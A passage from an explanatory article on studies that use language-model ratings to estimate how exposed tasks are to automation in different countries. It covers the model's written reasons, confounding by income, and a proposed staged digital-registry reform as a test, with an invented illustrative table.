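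These countries most consistently do better than others on the regulation and ethics part of the index, and the World Bank recommends starting with governance instead of infrastructure. In the poorer countries on the list, skills come second and digital infrastructure contributes least. This seems to conflict with the Atlas comparison, where digital infrastructure is most closely related to the AI-material share.

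The list shows how countries come to score above expectations on the index, while the Atlas comparison shows which parts of the index are associated with AI-material exposure. Rwanda has a Responsible AI Office and a privacy law that meets international standards, which may well help it adopt AI safely but don't digitize a workshop's paper accounts. A government that wanted to make more work automatable would probably do better to focus on its registries, payment systems and schools than on its regulation score.

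### The model's written reasons

Garg and colleagues also analysed the short reasons the language model gave for its ratings, to find more specific complements than national statistics can show. They paired reasons for the same task in two countries, one where the model rated the task as exposed and one where it did not, and replaced place names with a neutral marker.

Software searched one set of reasons for recurring patterns, which the team turned into 20 themes, such as paper records or the need for personal trust. The team then counted how often each theme appeared in 2,000 new pairs. All 20 were significantly more common on one side than on the other, even under a stricter threshold to allow for testing 20 themes at once.

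Machinery, structured records and connected digital systems come up more often in the reasons for exposed ratings, while scattered information, knowledge of local institutions and personal trust come up more often in the reasons for unexposed ones. For example, the model rated the task of recording test data for each batch of food as exposed in the Dominican Republic, because production machinery can feed the data into a company's software, but as unexposed in South Sudan, because the records are on paper.

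Checking a land title shows how this might work. Before a sale, someone has to confirm that the seller owns the plot and that nobody else has a claim to it. If the registry is digital, gives each plot a number and has clear rules for settling conflicting entries, software can search it and pass only the doubtful cases to a person. If the records are incomplete, the checker may need to know which clerk has the file, ask the neighbours about the boundary, or rely on a broker whom both sides trust, and software can't take over much of that work, however capable it is.

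Two countries with the same income could easily differ in this respect, because one may have reformed its land registry and the other not. This explanation is plausible, but the model's reasons are not evidence that the registries differ, because the model had no data on them. It was instructed to rate the task first and then write a reason, mentioning a feature of the country where possible. It may therefore have written the reason to justify a rating it had already given. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may not record how the model reached its ratings, and treat the themes as hypotheses.

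Some of the differences also follow almost automatically from the ratings. One theme is that weak internet or power makes automation unviable, which the model could hardly write alongside an exposed rating. Another is software that automates record-keeping, which appears more often when the model has just rated record-keeping as exposed. All 20 themes passed the test, but this link to the ratings makes that result less impressive than it sounds.

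The themes for replacement and assistance are somewhat less consistent, with 13 and 12 of 20 passing. Trust, legal authority and liability appear less often in the reasons for replace-only ratings. In engineering, for example, software can do the calculations and drafting, but a person may still have to approve the design and answer for mistakes. Strong institutions could therefore make more work automatable while keeping a person involved in it.

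Researchers could test these themes against real data by finding out which countries have digital land registries and comparing the Atlas's ratings for title checks among countries with similar incomes. If the ratings are no higher where the registry is digital, the model's reasons are probably generic stories about rich and poor countries. If ratings in those countries are higher for title checks but not for unrelated tasks such as cutting hair, general wealth would be a poor explanation for the difference.

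### Cause and effect

None of these comparisons shows that better connectivity, skills or institutions would raise exposure. Rich countries can afford more broadband, schools and trained officials, and these help countries become rich in turn. Connectivity and records may also be partly a result of earlier automation. A firm that bought payroll software in 2005 now has two decades of digital records and staff who are used to working with them, so it can easily add a newer system.

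Skills and computers are hard to separate for a similar reason. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that countries may have more computers partly because they have more skilled workers, but argue that computer use across a sector is plausibly independent of any one worker's choices. That is reasonable when comparing workers, but it doesn't help when comparing countries, because an educated workforce can lead an entire sector to buy computers.

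Measuring complements before a technology arrives solves part of the problem. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, considers computer use, training and education alongside each country's GDP per worker. Its GDP figures are from 2019, before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have affected them. But as with the worker surveys, an early date does not remove the influence of ordinary software.

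Adjusting for income can also hide a real effect. If broadband raises a country's income, higher wages may then make automation worthwhile and so increase exposure. Adjusting for GDP per capita removes this indirect effect of broadband. The adjusted correlations with the IMF's index could therefore be too low, but they could also be too high because GDP measures development imperfectly.

### What a reform in stages could show

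Garg and colleagues propose studying governments that digitise their records in stages. Suppose a country puts its land and business registries online in half of its districts in 2027 and in the rest in 2030. Researchers could compare the two groups in 2026 and 2029, when only the first has digital registries. The figures below are invented:

| Share of tasks that technology could take over | Early districts, 2026 to 2029 | Later districts, 2026 to 2029 | Extra rise in early districts |
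|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks based on records | 30% to 42% | 30% to 34% | 8 points |
| Tasks based on local knowledge and trust | 10% to 12% | 10% to 12% | 0 points |

The later districts show how exposure would have changed without the reform, for example because software improved. If the hypothesis is right, exposure should rise faster in the early districts for tasks based on records, and much less or not at all for tasks based on local knowledge and trust. Where technology does reach the second kind of task, Garg and colleagues expect it to assist workers more often than it replaces them. A general economic boom in the early districts would probably raise exposure for both kinds of task, so comparing the two helps rule out that explanation.

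The comparison works only if the government did not start with the districts that were already changing fastest. Governments often start there, because reform is easier where offices have computers and trained staff. Researchers would need to check that the two groups followed similar trends before 2027, or find a government willing to choose the order by lottery. Banks and law firms could also make the result less clear, since a firm with branches in both groups may change its procedures everywhere at once.

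The staff hours needed for each title check, or the number of offices that buy software for it, would be better measures of the outcome than language-model ratings. A model that associates digital records with automation would give higher ratings once its input described the reform, whether or not any office could now do the work with fewer people. Staff hours and software purchases measure adoption, which can lag behind exposure. A rise in adoption would be good evidence that the reform had made automation feasible, but exposure might have risen even if adoption did not rise within three years.
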